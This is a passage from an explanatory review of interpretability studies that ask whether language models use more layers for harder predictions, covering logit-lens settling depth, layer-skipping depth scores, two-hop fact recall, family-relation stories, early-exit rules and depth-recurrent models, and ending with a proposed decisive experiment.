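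Factual questions are a better test because their answers are rarely common words. In Pythia-6.9B, single-token answers first reached the top rank at about layer 15, while the first token of a multi-token answer did so only at about layer 25. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the tokens reached the top rank at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. This makes sense because "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text.

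For two-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, however, the results cover 353 prompts for the first token and 2,085 for the second, so the two tokens aren't compared on the same set of facts. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones, although later tokens still generally appeared after fewer layers than the first.

For multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options ("A" to "D", for example) rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and their order changed in the remaining layers until one settled at the top. To check this without the lens, they took the state at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and copied it into the same layer of a run on an exam question with lettered options. The model still answered with a letter when the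 state was copied in the lower layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the state was copied in the upper layers.

The switch came at about the layer where the lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, except in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" and lower-case letters disrupted this ranking. This is good evidence that the set of options is fixed before one of them is chosen. However, the comparison is between two steps of one prediction, not between easy and hard questions. The lower-layer copies may also have failed simply because the final position held little information about the task yet, as in the calendar experiments.

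### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues turned their layer-skipping results for later tokens into a single number that shows how high up the important layers are. If e(l) is the average effect that skipping layer l at earlier tokens has on higher layers at later ones, the depth score is

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

In a four-layer model with effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 2.0. If a harder problem raised the last effect to 0.3, the score would rise to 2.33.

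For Llama 3.1 70B, the score did not increase with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, or with the number of steps on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of facts in sequence. The test used 20 random examples at each level. Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

Replacing one prompt token's state with an average state also helps test whether harder predictions take more layers. If a model worked through an arithmetic expression step by step, the numbers used in later steps should affect the prediction up to higher layers. In Llama 3.1, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the same layer. However, this test can miss steps that happen at the final position, because once attention has copied all the numbers there, replacing the states at their original positions has no effect. In Claude Opus 4.5, intermediate results became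 both readable and causally effective one after another in the upper layers, which suggests that at least one large model does work step by step.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* extended the comparison to questions on everyday situations (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and high-school contest mathematics (AIME 2024). The table shows the results for the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

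| Signal | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers begin to strengthen the stream instead of erasing it | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| Logit lens's divergence from the final output falls by half | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| Over 30% of the lens's top five tokens match the final top five | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The hardest questions moved these boundaries by three layers at most. Models that DeepSeek trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't process each token more deeply either, so their advantage presumably comes from writing more tokens. The signals aren't fully reliable. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the second signal gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

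### Linear maps between a shallow and a deep model

If models don't use extra layers for harder problems, it is unclear what a deeper model does with them. Csordás and colleagues addressed this with their linear maps from the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to the 48-layer 14B version, one for every pair of layers. They scored each map f by its relative error:

error = |h(14B) − f(h(1.5B))| / |h(14B)|

Layers of the two models matched best at the same relative depth, so the researchers concluded that the larger model does the same computation in smaller steps. If it used its additional layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

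The error depends mostly on whatever makes up most of the vector. If the map completely missed an intermediate result that accounted for 1% of the vector's squared length, that would add an error of only 0.1. The larger model could therefore compute something new without changing the overall pattern. The maps were also not compared across easy and hard problems.

### How both results can be right

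The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out upper-layer work at the final position that affects only the token about to be predicted. If a hard question needs more of that work, its answer can become readable in a higher layer without raising the score. The score also stays the same if the effect of every layer doubles, or if a problem uses layers 8 to 22 evenly instead of layers 10 to 20, since the average layer is 15 in both ranges.

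Averaging over tokens can also hide a difference, because a written solution to a hard problem consists mostly of ordinary words. If five tokens in a hundred settled 20 layers later than the rest, the average would rise by only one layer.

A token can become readable in a late layer for reasons other than a longer computation. It may be rare, or the text may leave several good candidates. Gupta and colleagues found differences between kinds of token, whereas Csordás and colleagues looked for differences between problems. The two results conflict only if "easy" means the same thing in both.

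### What settling depth measures

Settling depth seems like a natural measure of difficulty because it excludes guesses that later layers change. Lioubashevski and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news text, keeping only predictions that settled within the first 85% of the layers. On average, the top token settled first, then the second-ranked token, and so on through the fifth.

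They proposed that the model determines one rank at a time and that a signal in its hidden state triggers the move to the next. A classifier given a single hidden state identified the rank being determined with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. They also copied hidden states between two positions with the same final prediction. The prediction at the new position often settled immediately if the copied state came from the layer where the top token had settled or a later one, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer.

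The same order appeared, down to the fourth token, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights. An untrained model has learned nothing, so the order can't come from a learned strategy. The spacing of the scores may be a simpler explanation. Among many random scores, the gap between first and second place is on average about twice the gap between second and third, so small changes in later layers will keep reordering the lower ranks after the top one has settled. A copied state would also keep its wide gap, which could explain the result of the second test without a switch.

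If this is right, settling depth partly measures how far the leading token is ahead of the others. A prediction with a large lead would settle early even if the model took as many steps to reach it as it takes for one with a small lead.

### When the first step of two comes too late

Difficulty is easier to define for questions that need two facts, because the second lookup depends on the first. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They removed prompts that a model could complete by a shortcut, for example if it also completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

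The states were read with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a separate prompt that makes the model describe the entity the state represents. The table shows the average layer at which Lennon first became readable at "Imagine" and Ono at the final position. In the failed cases, the model gave each fact correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong.

| Model | Layers | Lennon, correct | Lennon, failed | Ono, correct | Ono, failed |
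|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In every model, the first answer appeared in lower layers than the second, which suggests that the two lookups happen in sequence. Biran and colleagues argue that failures occur when the first lookup finishes so late that the layers above no longer contain the fact needed for the second. LLaMA 3 8B fits this explanation well, since the first answer appeared three layers later in failed cases than in successful ones. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases, which doesn't fit. The averages also leave out the many cases in which the method never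 found the first answer.

In a more direct test, researchers gave the model extra layers by taking a state from a higher layer, putting it back into a lower layer at the same position, and letting the model continue from there. This "back-patching" corrected 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and position. They counted a case as a success if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some successes may be due to luck. At the final position, the combinations that worked best in LLaMA 2 13B moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

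These results suggest that a two-step question takes more layers than either of its steps alone. They also suggest that the model can't move the second step to later layers when the first finishes late, which fits the fixed depth that Csordás and colleagues describe.

### Family relations with two to ten steps

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test by varying the number of steps while keeping the answer to a single token. They generated short family stories that end just before the answer. In one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, so the last sentence, "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", should continue with "daughter". The stories contained two to ten relations, with 100 stories of each length.

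In most of the smaller models, the logit lens began to show the right answer at the same layer for stories of all lengths, and accuracy was poor throughout. In Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Curth and colleagues suspect that earlier work missed such differences because it defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

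They also changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and restored the original state at one layer and position at a time. In longer stories, information about the changed relation generally moved to other tokens at a lower layer. It also began to reach the final position at a lower layer in stories that originally contained only brothers and sisters, but not in stories with more varied relations. So a harder problem can take up more layers by starting sooner, and an average layer number might not reflect this or could even fall. The patching tests included wrong answers, since they required only that the change in the story alter the model's prediction.

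The researchers then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task in two ways. After full fine-tuning, which changed all the weights, the right answer became readable in later layers for longer stories. After LoRA, which here made small adjustments to the attention weights only, it became readable at about the same depth for every length. Patching, a causal test, did show the same LoRA models adapting to length, with the same stories and answers. By that measure, models trained either way started combining relations in earlier layers and finished in later ones when the stories were longer.

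The fully fine-tuned models lost the ability to predict ordinary text and did worse on stories longer than those in training. The LoRA models kept their general ability and handled stories of 11 to 15 steps. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that must handle ordinary text needs its lowest layers to combine word pieces, which leaves fewer layers for a hard problem.

### Stopping at an early layer

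If easy predictions finish early, a model should be able to stop there and save the remaining computation. Lioubashevski and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL by stopping once their classifier indicated that the top token had settled. The table compares this stopping rule with two older ones, each at its most accurate setting.

| Rule for stopping | Next word correct | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier detects that the top token has settled | 40.0% | 1.185 |
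| Top token is far ahead of the second | 35.9% | 1.126 |
| State barely changes between layers | 37.5% | 1.003 |

A speed-up of 1.185 corresponds to skipping about 16% of the layers. The speed-up is an estimate, because the researchers still ran the layers they counted as skipped. Attention at later tokens uses those layers' states, so a system that stopped early would have to replace them.

Stopping early also loses information about lower-ranked tokens, which matters when a program samples from several candidates. When GPT-2 XL's top-ranked token was wrong, its second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if that second token had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only in the last layer.

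More recent results leave open the possibility of skipping layers for some tokens. In their 2026 revision, Gupta and colleagues report that stopping at layer 10 would give the model's final token almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words. The last tokens of multi-token facts were also much easier to read at early layers than the first tokens. But the kind of word coming next isn't known in advance. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) examined six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B, and found that tokens settle late in most of them. That study used the logit lens, which tends to place predictions later than the tuned lens does, so a trained readout might show that more layers can be skipped.

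### Models that reuse their layers

A depth-recurrent model applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can change without changing its weights. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, studied two of them on multiple-choice questions: Huginn-3.5B with 32 passes and Ouro-1.4B with four. Often the highest-scoring option was already the final one while the scores were still changing considerably.

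| Option | Score after pass 8 | Change by the last pass | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +3 | 8 |
| B | 4 | +2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | +5 | 6 |

Option A stays ahead, even though it leads by 1 and one score will change by 5. Part of the change is common to all three options, so it doesn't affect the comparisons between them. The rest makes B fall further behind A and gives C a gain of 2, but C would need more than 4 to overtake A. A rule based only on the size of the changes would require a lead of more than 10 before calling A safe.

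Luo and Yu calculated how much each of these effects contributes. When they scored the options by their full text, accounting for which option gained and how far it trailed let them identify the final answer earlier by 22% to 34% of the total depth, in addition to the gain from removing the common change. In a separate test that scored only the option labels, the final answer first led after 38% to 46% of the passes on average, whereas the rule based on size did not identify it until 68% to 79%.

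These figures overstate how early a model could stop. The calculation uses the final scores, which are unknown until the last pass. It also counts the first checkpoint at which the final answer leads, even if another option takes the lead before the end. With four options, some of those matches will occur by chance.

Extra passes didn't always improve Huginn's answers. The table compares its answers after an intermediate pass with those after the last pass, for 128 exam questions from MMLU and 128 science questions from ARC.

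| Questions and starting pass | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, pass 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 |
| MMLU, pass 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 |
| MMLU, pass 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| ARC, pass 4 | 23 | 27 | 51 |
| ARC, pass 8 | 21 | 12 | 44 |
| ARC, pass 16 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

On MMLU, the passes after the fourth corrected more answers than they made wrong. The second half of the passes changed 20 answers on MMLU and 29 on ARC, with no gain in accuracy on either. Huginn's final accuracy under this scoring was 34% on MMLU and 21% on ARC, so many of these changes replaced one near-guess with another. Luo and Yu did not sort the questions by difficulty, so the results can't show whether harder ones need more passes.

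Csordás and colleagues found some evidence that harder predictions might take more layers. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, including one that reuses its layers. All of them used more depth for later steps of a calculation, and the model with reused layers did so most clearly. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answer, not the question too. Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic had only a marginal effect. Transformers can evidently use more layers for harder predictions, but ordinary pretraining may not encourage it. This evidence comes from a few examples that the researchers inspected by hand.

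### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would need questions that differ in the number of dependent steps but not in prompt length, answer token or the model's accuracy. The family stories come close, but stories with more steps are also longer, and the models got many of them wrong. Padding the short stories with irrelevant relations would remove the difference in length, and keeping only correct answers would help with the errors.

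For each question, the experimenter would swap one intermediate result at a time for another, at the position where the model uses it, and find the highest layer at which the swap still changes the answer. If depth follows difficulty, that layer should be higher for the last intermediate result with every added step, and deeper models should handle more steps before accuracy drops. If models use a fixed depth, the layer should stay the same, and accuracy should drop once a question has more steps than that depth allows. Recording settling depth on the same questions would show whether readouts track the causal result or only the size of the leading token's advantage. In a depth-recurrent model, the experimenter could also add passes to see whether questions with more steps need more passes to settle on the right answer.
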